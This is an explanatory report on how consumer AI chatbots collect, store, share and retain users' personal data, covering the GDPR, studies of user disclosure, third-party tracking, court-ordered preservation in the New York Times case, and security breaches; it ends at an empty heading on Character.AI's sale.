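# Personal data in corporate AI tools: collection, storage, reuse for training, and data protection law

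## The copies made when personal data enters an AI tool

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These American companies run their chatbots on servers rather than on the user's phone or laptop, so whatever a person types, uploads or dictates goes to one of the companies before an answer comes back. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes people treating it as a therapist, a professional assistant or a friend. The text that reaches the companies mentions illnesses, debts and trouble at work, and some of it concerns relatives and colleagues who have never used the tool.

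### Answering a prompt and training on it

Each chatbot is built on a large language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict text. The software cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, the same question can get different answers.

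Training sets a model's weights. At first the model's predictions are close to random. The developer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the word that really came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. In pre-training, the developer does this with very large collections of web pages, licensed datasets and other material. Anthropic compares the resulting model to a sophisticated autocomplete. In post-training, people rate several answers to the same prompt or supply good answers as examples, and the developer adjusts the weights again so that the model produces more answers of the preferred kind. Users' conversations can also become training material. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out.

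Answering a prompt does not change the model's weights. If a chatbot brings up a user's diagnosis a week after they discussed it, that is because the company's software saved a note and gave it to the model along with the new question. Training on the conversation is a separate step, which the company performs later on stored text. The conversation is therefore stored even if the user refuses training, and deleting it does not alter any model the company has already trained on it.

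### Personal data, controllers and processors

The vocabulary for discussing these copies comes largely from European law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Even without a name, a location, an account number or a combination of physical, genetic or social details is enough if someone could work out from it who the person is. Under the regulation's preamble, this test covers every means of identification that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. A record with a code in place of a name is therefore still personal data if further information could link the code back to the person, and only anonymous information falls outside the law.

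Article 9 gives stronger protection to some personal data, usually called special category data. This includes data that reveals a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also includes genetic data, health data, data on sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone.

Data protection law places responsibility on the controller, which the European Commission's plain-language guidance defines as the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI company can be either. In a consumer service, which a person uses under a personal account, the company is the controller. Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as controller for users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. In a business service, the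 commercial customer is the controller and Anthropic the processor, according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* A hospital is therefore responsible when its secretary summarises a patient's letter under the hospital's own contract, while the AI company is responsible if the patient's family pastes the same letter into a personal account.

### One letter, several copies

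Suppose a person receives a letter from a hospital's genetics clinic. The letter gives their sibling's name, date of birth and diagnosis, explains that the illness is inherited, and recommends a test. The recipient pastes the whole letter into a consumer chatbot and asks what it means for their children. The sibling's diagnosis is special category data, as both health data and genetic data. The letter is also information about the recipient, who may carry the same gene, and indirectly about the children.

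The table lists the copies that may be made, according to what the three companies published in 2026. Few letters would end up in all six places, since much depends on the provider, the user's settings and which conversations the company selects.

| Copy | Who holds it | Can the user see it? | Can the user delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | The provider and the firms that store data for it | Yes, in the chat history | Yes, apart from security and legal exceptions |
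| Memory entry | The provider | In part | Yes, but separately from the conversation |
| Copy held for safety review | The provider, sometimes with contractors | No | No |
| Extract shown to a human reviewer | The provider and its contractors | No | Usually not, once the provider has cut the link to the account |
| Training example | The provider | No | In part: de-identified copies may remain |
| Traces in the model's weights | Whoever holds the model | No | No |

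These answers describe the ordinary settings in the product. A formal request for access under data protection law can sometimes reach further.

The conversation log is the copy that people know about, and most of the others derive from it. OpenAI stores it on its own systems and those of service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. A memory entry is a fact or summary that the chatbot keeps for later conversations, in this case perhaps that the user has a sibling with a certain illness and is thinking about a test. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, says that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, and that the summary shown to the user may omit some of what the system can use. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search. OpenAI's example is a dietary preference in a search for restaurants, and a search for a specialist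 could include the name of the illness in the same way.

Safety review begins with automated filters that look for breaches of the provider's rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the text of a flagged conversation for up to two years and the filter's scores for up to seven. Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to train its safety models, even if the user has not allowed training in general, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. A hospital letter is unlikely to trigger a filter meant to catch abuse, though a distressed or angry exchange about it might be more likely to.

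Human reviewers see conversations for a different reason, to judge and improve the answers. Cox reported in September 2026, from leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google disconnects chats from the user's account before service providers receive them, so the reviewed chats remain even when the user deletes their activity. Disconnecting the chats gives the user some protection, but it does much less for the sibling, whose name is in the body of the letter and not in the account details.

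A training example may consist of the letter, the chatbot's answer and perhaps a reviewer's rating or improved version. Whether one exists depends first on a setting. As of November 2026, OpenAI had training switched on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, while Anthropic trains on ordinary chats only if the user allows it. Even after opting out, a ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up button under an answer may send the entire conversation, letter included, into training. Anthropic says that before training it removes the link to the user's email address or other ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. This de-identification may not be enough here, because a rare illness, a named clinic and a family relationship may together identify one person even without names.

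Traces in the weights are the least certain of the six. OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of the text they process, and Anthropic says that models "do not store text like a database". Both are fair descriptions of the format, since the weights contain no file with the letter in it, but someone might still be able to get its contents back out. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which is called memorisation, and both companies remove duplicated text to make this rarer. European regulators have differed on whether a model itself contains personal data. In 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg concluded that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights over their data do not apply to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, disagrees, according to *EDPB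 weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an analysis from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of getting such data through queries, intentionally or not. The EDPB left the authorities to judge each model case by case, and the company must document that its model is anonymous.

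### Four kinds of harm

The danger most people think of first is that a contractor, an employee, a hacker or a stranger will read the personal data. This requires only access to a stored copy, not a failure of the model. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a press report that 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had been exposed on Google.

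A model's output can also expose personal data, if the company trains the model on the letter and it later gives somebody else the sibling's name and illness. *GroupGPT* (2026), which describes a chat assistant for groups, likewise distinguishes ordinary failures of data security from risks that arise from memorisation. The two need different evidence. An assurance that models do not store text like a database is relevant to what the model might output, but not to who can read the logs. Securing the logs does not stop a model from revealing parts of them that it has memorised.

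Personal data can be used against someone even if nobody unauthorised sees it. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company may use personal data to personalise advertisements for people on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with advertisers, so an advertisement can draw on someone's data without the advertiser learning it. Google said in May 2026 that it was not using Gemini chats for advertising and would say clearly if that changed. Profiling is the wider term for automated evaluation of a person's health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Data can also be used against someone in legal proceedings. OpenAI's policy allows disclosure to authorities and other third parties to meet a legal obligation. If a conversation lawfully reaches the other side in a dispute over an insurance claim, it could harm the sibling or the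 user.

The last outcome is loss of control without further harm. Nobody reads the copies, no model repeats them and no one acts on them, but the person can no longer find or remove them all. Whether this counts as a harm is debatable. Someone who never learns of a copy and never suffers from it seems no worse off. However, nobody can tell in advance which copies will stay harmless, and EU legislators treated control as an aim in itself. They wrote in the preamble to the European Union regulation that people "should have control of their own personal data", though they added that the right to data protection is not absolute. In practice, this is the most common of the four outcomes and the hardest to measure, because there is nothing for an outsider to observe.

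Suppose a user pastes a letter containing a sibling's personal data into an AI tool without the sibling's agreement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's own wishes, so a setting in the user's account cannot provide the sibling's consent. The user does not break the regulation by pasting the letter, because it exempts purely personal or household activity, but this exemption does not cover the company that provides the tool. Google says that it processes personal data users supply about other people in order to answer requests, and that it relies on legitimate interest, a legal ground that does not require consent. Researchers call this problem interdependent privacy, because one person's disclosure exposes another. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models protect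 personal information in such situations.

Anthropic lists rights of access, correction, deletion and objection for people who, like the sibling, are not its users, depending on where they live. But it does not link personal data in its training material to particular individuals, which it says limits its ability to find the data relating to someone who asks. For a complaint about an answer that contains their data, it wants details such as a screenshot, the prompt or the relevant web addresses. The sibling has none of these, and would first have to hear from the user that the letter had gone into a chatbot.

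## What people disclose and what the tools collect

Estimates of how often people send AI tools something like the genetics clinic's letter depend on whose conversations researchers can see and what they count as personal. The most direct evidence comes from users who downloaded their own chat histories and gave them to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 300 such histories, half from the United States and half from Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the GDPR's definitions to what users wrote in about 756,000 exchanges between January 2023 and October 2025. The model labeled 22% of exchanges and 35% of conversations as containing personal data. The most common kinds were location, family and friends, and health.

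About half of the conversations on health and mental health contained personal data, as did more than half of those about job hunting and drafting emails. Job applications need a career history and emails need names, so people disclose a good deal during routine tasks. The share of participants who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% at first to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. The participants were heavy users, however, because the researchers recruited only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants also had to hand over their histories in return for payment, which probably kept away those with the most to hide. GPT-4o's labels were also imperfect, matching the researchers' own judgement on personal data 79% of the time.

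*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found a higher share, with personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from paid donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Work and education made up a quarter of that information, and about 8,000 messages were labelled as containing account credentials, such as passwords. Part of the gap between 22% and 34.5% comes from the instructions, which told the labelling model to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. That assumption is generous, since a study of Microsoft's Copilot cited in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that only about one in five health conversations involved the user's own symptoms or conditions. The 34.5% is best read as an upper estimate for these donors.

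The most detailed count of health disclosures comes from the same pool of donors. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users and found personal health data in 21%. Most of it was mild, such as diet, exercise or an age given to make a question clearer. About 6,500 conversations, 3.6% of the total, contained riskier details: a named hospital or doctor, a patient number, or a stigmatised condition such as HIV or drug use. The model treated any symptom as the user's own, which raises the count. But software had already removed names, places and phone numbers from the text, which lowers the count of identifying details.

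Older public collections of chatbot conversations show less. *Trust No Bot* (2024) reported deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, which comes from a free chatbot that required no account. Karnam and colleagues report that nearly 95% of WildChat's users have only one conversation in it, so it cannot show how much one person reveals over months.

### The companies' own figures and surveys

AI companies hold far larger samples, but they publish the topics of conversations, not the personal information people disclose in them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI and outside economists, used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, without anyone reading them. Only 1.9% of the messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. That figure is a poor measure of disclosure,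 because a request to polish a resignation letter would count as writing, whatever personal details it contained. The sample also omits people who had opted out of training, users under 18, people who were not logged in, and deleted conversations, which may well contain the most sensitive material.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 for the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and again reports topics and types of request. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) reports OpenAI's January 2026 estimates that health care accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages and that 40 million people ask about it each day. These figures include questions about bills and insurance.

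Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them to about 639,000 from different users, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The study counted only people who asked what they should do and excluded requests for objective information, so it would leave out someone who pasted in a test result and asked what the terms meant.

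Surveys measure how many people use AI tools better than they measure what people disclose to them. About half of American adults say they have used an AI tool, according to Pew Research Center figures in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). Karnam and colleagues surveyed 300 donors, and 45% said they used ChatGPT for medical advice.

Small studies of students help explain why people disclose so much. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), one student described typing out insecurities and fears that would be hard to share "even with a close friend". The students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to disclose whatever they thought the chatbot needed for a good answer. Some also weighed the effort of removing details, or treated information differently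 when it belonged to someone else. Disclosure is hard to discourage because revealing personal details often improves the reply.

### More than the user meant to send

ChatGPT keeps more than the text people type. The exports that Karnam and colleagues worked with also contain the time of each message, the model that answered, the user's ratings of answers and a list of conversations shared with others. They include a profile with the user's name, email address and phone number, which the researchers chose not to collect.

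Uploaded files and images can contain more personal data than the task requires. A person who wants one line of a blood test explained may upload the whole report, including the patient number and the doctor's name. A photograph can show other people or an address, and the file may record the time and place. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC News that people should not upload medical files without first removing all personal information. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported that Google said in the summer of 2026 that it would train AI on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opt out.

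Audio captures tone, accent and background voices as well as words. Speaking aloud may also change what people say. Karnam and colleagues found that users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of audio exchanges, compared with 14% of other exchanges, and that companion-like exchanges were the most likely to contain personal data. People who want company may simply prefer to talk, so this does not establish that speaking aloud causes disclosure.

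Memory features also store notes that the user did not write. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries in the ChatGPT histories of 80 of the same donors. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without being asked. About 28% of the entries contained personal data and 7% contained special category data, and 35% of the donors had health information in memory. About half of the entries recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure in career decisions.

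According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, ChatGPT could save useful details without being asked, which is consistent with the 96% figure. The documentation also said that OpenAI trained the system not to save sensitive information proactively, which is harder to reconcile with the health entries. Both figures contain some error. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", so they would have missed requests phrased differently, and GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched human labels 74% of the time.

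Zaman and Hoque found almost the same proportion, 95%, among 7,051 entries from 766 users. They also noticed that memory can record a temporary complaint as a lasting fact. For example, a question about a cough became a note that the user has a persistent cough, and such a note can remain after the illness ends. These studies may now be difficult to repeat, because by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of entries with a summary as the default, and the researchers believe that exports no longer contain the entries.

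Linked accounts extend collection to material the user never typed into the chatbot. Google's Gemini can draw on a user's email, calendar and stored files, and Zaman and Hoque point out that a health question in the chat may then interact with their contents. AI agents, which act for the user in services such as email or messaging, go further. To find the date of one appointment, an agent may read dozens of messages, most of them irrelevant and many written by people who had no part in the request. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the main EU regulator for many large technology companies, addressed agents in a statement in December 2026.

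Once a user turns on activity recording, an AI tool can collect data without the user asking it anything. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Computer History, an optional feature that, according to Axios, lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. Someone might turn it on to find a document again, but the record could also show visits to a bank, a clinic's booking page or a dating site. Meta's smart glasses collect data away from the screen, and Meta's privacy policy allows it to use some interactions through them to personalise content and advertising.

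AI tools can be built to collect and keep less personal data. Apple processes AI requests on the user's device when it can, and says it uses data from harder requests, which go to its servers, only to answer them. The drawback, Axios notes, is that Apple can keep and use less of a person's history to tailor later answers.

### What twenty chatbot websites sent to other companies

A web page can also include code from firms other than the one that runs it, for advertising, customer support or measuring traffic. This code makes the visitor's browser contact those firms directly. In *Tracking Conversations*, published in April 2026, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues tested how much of a chat reaches other firms this way on 20 popular services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, PolyBuzz, Kimi, Qwen Chat, Manus, Genspark, Meta AI, Duck.ai, SeaArt,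 OpenRouter, Poe, Mistral and ChatOn.

The researchers opened a new account on each website and typed the same prompt, "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health matter with a request that implies a location. They used Chrome because, unlike Safari and Firefox, it does not block trackers, and they recorded all traffic from when the page began loading until the answer ended. They decoded the traffic and searched it for the prompt, the reply, the chat's title and web address, and the account's name and email address, including scrambled versions of each. They also identified the owner of every receiving address, so that traffic from Gemini to another Google service did not count as going to a third party.

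Seventeen of the 20 websites contacted at least one third party, and 47 outside companies received traffic in all. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. The details varied a great deal:

| What reached third parties | Websites | Examples of recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text of the prompt and the answer | Genspark, SeaArt, ChatOn | Microsoft Clarity |
| The full prompt inside a map request | Genspark | Google Maps |
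| A page title containing the prompt or a word from it | Kimi, Claude, Manus, Genspark | Google's advertising service (Kimi); Intercom, a customer-support firm (Claude, Manus) |
| The chat's web address or identifier | 15 of the 20 | Google, Meta, TikTok, Microsoft |
| Name and email address | Several, including Claude, Mistral and Character.AI | Intercom (Claude, Mistral); the error-monitoring service Sentry (email, Character.AI) |
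| A scrambled email address | Perplexity, SeaArt | Singular, an advertising analytics firm (Perplexity); TikTok (SeaArt) |

The most serious leak came from session replay, a tool that records what appears on a visitor's screen so that the website's operator can play it back. On a chatbot's page, that includes the conversation. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn used Microsoft Clarity for session replay, and Clarity received users' questions, parts of the answers, and users' names and email addresses. Microsoft's own Copilot also uses Clarity, but the researchers found no readable conversation text in what it sent.

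A recipient of a chat's URL can link several events to one conversation, even though the URL usually does not reveal the chat's contents and on many services only the account holder can open it. Where users can share chats by link, the URL may also lead to the text itself. Hashing, the usual way to scramble an email address, offers limited protection because it turns the same address into the same code on every website. TikTok can therefore match a SeaArt user to that person's activity on other sites that send TikTok the code.

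Private or temporary chats, which seven of the services offered, greatly reduced tracking. In those sessions, only three outside companies received any traffic, and none of it contained the chat's content or the user's identity. Providers describe these modes mainly in terms of storage, training and personalisation, and hardly mention the reduction in tracking. All 20 services disclose in their privacy policies that they may use data for purposes such as analytics or support, but eight name none of the outside companies that the researchers saw receiving it. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn name some recipients but not Clarity.

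The study tested one prompt per mode on each website, in one browser, and did not test phone apps. It also recorded only what the browser sent. A provider could still pass data on from its own servers, so Gemini's result shows only that the browser traffic stayed within Google, not that Google collected less. The traffic also doesn't show what a recipient may do with the data. A contract may require a support firm such as Intercom to act only for the chatbot's provider, whereas an advertising network usually uses data for its own purposes.

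### Inferring what nobody wrote

A provider can learn sensitive facts that a user never states. Someone who asks which cheeses to avoid and, a month later, how maternity pay works is probably pregnant, even if they never say so. The time of a request can also be revealing. Anthropic (2026) found from its hourly usage data that people most often ask Claude for sleep advice around 5 a.m. A month of such requests from one person may point to insomnia or a new baby, though a single request means little. Models are good at this kind of guessing because they have learned from huge amounts of text which subjects, phrases and habits go together.

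Zaman and Garimella took the histories of their 1,057 donors and removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, to guess each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which combines how often the guesses are right with how many members of each group the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common group. The first 5% of a history was typically enough to guess country and gender.

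Some of this is unsurprising, since a person who writes in Portuguese is more likely to be Brazilian than Pakistani. But the model failed to identify half of the women, largely because it associated technical questions with men, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It also placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English. Such profiling exposes personal details about people who fit the model's stereotypes and misdescribes everyone else, and because the details are inferred, neither group has a statement of its own to correct.

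The evidence is weaker for the traits that the law protects most. Using the ChatGPT logs of 212 Indian donors, Llama 3.3 scored 0.71 on religion and 0.52 on voting preference. If about four-fifths of the donors were Hindu, as in India at large, answering "Hindu" every time would also have scored about 0.71. The model may therefore not have inferred religion from the logs at all, although it scored 0.83 using the same donors' YouTube searches. Newer models may do better, or may refuse to guess.

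Inference also complicates promises about sensitive topics. Meta says it does not use conversations about health, politics or religion to personalise advertising, according to Axios. Such a rule clearly covers a chat about a diagnosis, but less clearly covers a conclusion about someone's health drawn from chats about recipes and sleep. Rewording can help with the plainer cases. Dash and colleagues trained models to rephrase questions so that they no longer tied a sensitive fact to the user, and more than 94% of the new versions succeeded while keeping the meaning. They tested this against their own imitation of ChatGPT's memory, not against everything a provider could infer from a long history.

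### Work done on personal accounts

Employees enter other people's data into AI tools. In June 2025, 27% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were work-related, about 716 million a day, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Writing was the most common work task, and about two-thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied, which may be a customer's complaint or a colleague's appraisal. Anthropic has found that some people use Claude to create clinical documentation. Neither company has published how much of this material identifies clients or patients. OpenAI's figures also exclude business plans, so they cannot show how many employees have an approved alternative.

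Business contracts usually bar the provider from training on the data, while personal accounts may allow it by default. The employer may not know that the data has left the company, and the employee may not recognise it as sensitive. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, one student was unsure what information would be most sensitive for a financial adviser.

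In September 2024 the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria reported that a child protection worker had entered names and other personal details from a family's case into ChatGPT while drafting a report for the Children's Court. The commissioner concluded that this had disclosed the information to OpenAI and put it outside the control of the worker's department. The commissioner ordered the department to block its child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools.

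## How long conversations are kept and who else can get them

The Victorian child protection worker could have deleted the ChatGPT conversation about the family, but copies might have survived. A court, a hacker or the buyer of a bankrupt company can only get conversations that still exist, so how long a provider keeps them affects what others can get.

### What happens after a user presses delete

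When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history straight away. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the company's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and does the same when someone deletes a whole account. OpenAI still has the chat until it is permanently deleted.

Part of the delay in deleting data is technical. Large services keep the same data on several machines in case one fails, and make backups to restore damaged systems. Removing a single record from a backup is awkward, so companies often wait for the whole backup to expire. Google's general retention policy allows about two months to clear deleted data from its working systems and up to six months to clear it from its encrypted backups.

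Some copies are kept longer. OpenAI keeps conversations when it must for legal or security reasons, and Anthropic has a two-year retention period for flagged conversations for similar reasons. Copies that the provider has separated from the user's account also survive deletion, and Google keeps chats its reviewers have seen for up to three years. Deleting a conversation does not remove text that a website has already sent to another firm, as Genspark did with Microsoft Clarity, or undo training already done.

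The table compares consumer services under terms published by late 2025. Companies change these terms often, so anyone relying on a figure should check the provider's current page.

| Service | If the user deletes nothing | After the user deletes a chat | Effect of the training setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Stays in the account | Up to 30 days | None on the period |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Stays in the chat history | Up to 30 days | Allowing training extends storage on Anthropic's systems from 30 days to five years |
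| Gemini (Google) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 months, or no limit | About two months, longer in backups; up to three years for reviewed chats | Turning activity off cuts storage to 72 hours |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 18 months by default | No separate figure | None on the period |
| Meta AI | No fixed period | No fixed period | None stated |
| Grok (xAI) | Stays in the account | Up to 30 days | None stated |

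The first column matters most for people who rarely delete anything. Under their default settings, Google and Microsoft would by now have deleted a question asked in 2023 about a miscarriage, but it would still be stored in ChatGPT. Terms can also change quickly. Until August 2025, Anthropic kept everyone's Claude conversations for 30 days, then extended the period for users who allow training because developing a model takes years.

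OpenAI keeps "temporary" chats for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them for up to 72 hours. Administrators of OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu services decide how long to keep conversations. Some firms that build on OpenAI's models have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI does not log prompts or answers.

### Courts: the New York Times case

A lawsuit can override all of these periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and other publishers joined. In American civil cases, each side must preserve relevant evidence and hand it over, a process called discovery. The publishers argued that ChatGPT was giving readers text they would otherwise have paid for, and that deleted conversations might show this. At a hearing in January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, wondered whether users who heard about the case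 might delete chats to cover their tracks, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*. Wang refused the publishers' request to make OpenAI preserve deleted chats at that point but granted it in May.

For the next four months, OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most firms that used OpenAI's models in their own software. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve. OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and appealed. It put the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

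The two sides settled this dispute in October 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September, but had to keep what it had already preserved and continue preserving the output of agreed accounts. Data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom was exempt. OpenAI's legal store may therefore still hold a copy of a chat that an American deleted in June 2025. When OpenAI announced the change, it gave no date for deleting the remaining data.

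The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and OpenAI says they first asked for 1.4 billion. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million. They then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to hand over the full sample.

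OpenAI argued its case publicly in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The sample came at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so nearly all of it would belong to people with no connection to the case. The Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants could read it. The publishers argued that they could not check a search that OpenAI designed and ran, and that they needed ordinary conversations as well as infringing ones to see how people use ChatGPT.

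In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Both judges accepted that users had real privacy interests but considered three safeguards sufficient: cutting the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting what the lawyers could do with the material through a protective order. Stein also found that no rule obliged a court to choose the least intrusive method. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT users had handed over their words voluntarily.

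That reasoning applies better to the account holder than to the people they write about, such as the sibling in the genetics letter, who did not volunteer any information.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and had removed so much from the 20 million that they were "unusable". A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI did not immediately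 respond to a request for comment. These are one side's allegations, but they show a conflict, because the details that OpenAI removes to protect users may be ones that the publishers need.

The publishers also alleged that OpenAI already had large stores of de-identified, searchable conversations that it had not properly described to the court. If so, OpenAI keeps a lot of conversation text outside the chat histories that users can see and delete.

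OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that the publishers' own experts had found similarly low rates. The result supports OpenAI's complaint that the publishers were asking for millions of irrelevant chats. It also supports Wang's reason for ordering their disclosure, that irrelevant chats could help OpenAI's defence, because OpenAI could not have offered a rate of reproduction from suspicious conversations alone.

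### Conversations that became public

Sharing features have exposed conversations without a court order or a hack. ChatGPT's share button created a web page of the conversation that anyone with the link could open. In 2025 OpenAI also offered a checkbox that let search engines find the page. Some users ticked it without understanding what it did, or thought it was part of sending a link to a friend. At the end of July 2025, journalists used ordinary Google searches to find thousands of these chats, some about mental health, work or relationships. OpenAI withdrew the checkbox within days and asked search engines to drop the pages.

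By then, copies existed outside OpenAI's site. 404 Media reported in August 2025 that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the shared conversations. OpenAI could remove the pages from its site and press Google to remove the search results, but it could not delete copies that others had saved. The pages did not show usernames, but a conversation could still identify someone if it included, for example, a pasted CV with a name, employer and phone number.

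Other providers had similar problems that year. The 370,000 Grok conversations on Google came from a share button that created links search engines could read, with no checkbox. Reporters found several hundred shared Claude conversations in search results. In Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, a share button could post a conversation to a public feed, and people published questions about their health and legal problems, apparently thinking the questions were private.

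A provider can prevent most of this by telling search engines not to index shared pages and by making links expire, but it cannot stop a recipient from passing on a link or copying the text.

### Security failures

Security failures can expose conversations that nobody chose to share. In March 2023, a bug in software that ChatGPT used for temporary data storage let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, the first message of a new one. OpenAI took the service offline and found that the bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

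In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot provider, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat messages and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. It is not publicly known whether anyone else had found it before Wiz.

Personal data can also leak through an AI company's suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a firm that measured traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker got names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, because Mixpanel had none. Jazlan and colleagues found that three chatbot websites sent readable text to a session replay firm, and a breach of a supplier like that would expose the conversations themselves.

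These cases involved ordinary faults such as a software bug or a missing password. They cannot show how often breaches occur, because companies may fail to detect an intrusion. OpenAI describes itself as "one of the most targeted organizations in the world".

### The sale of Character.AI

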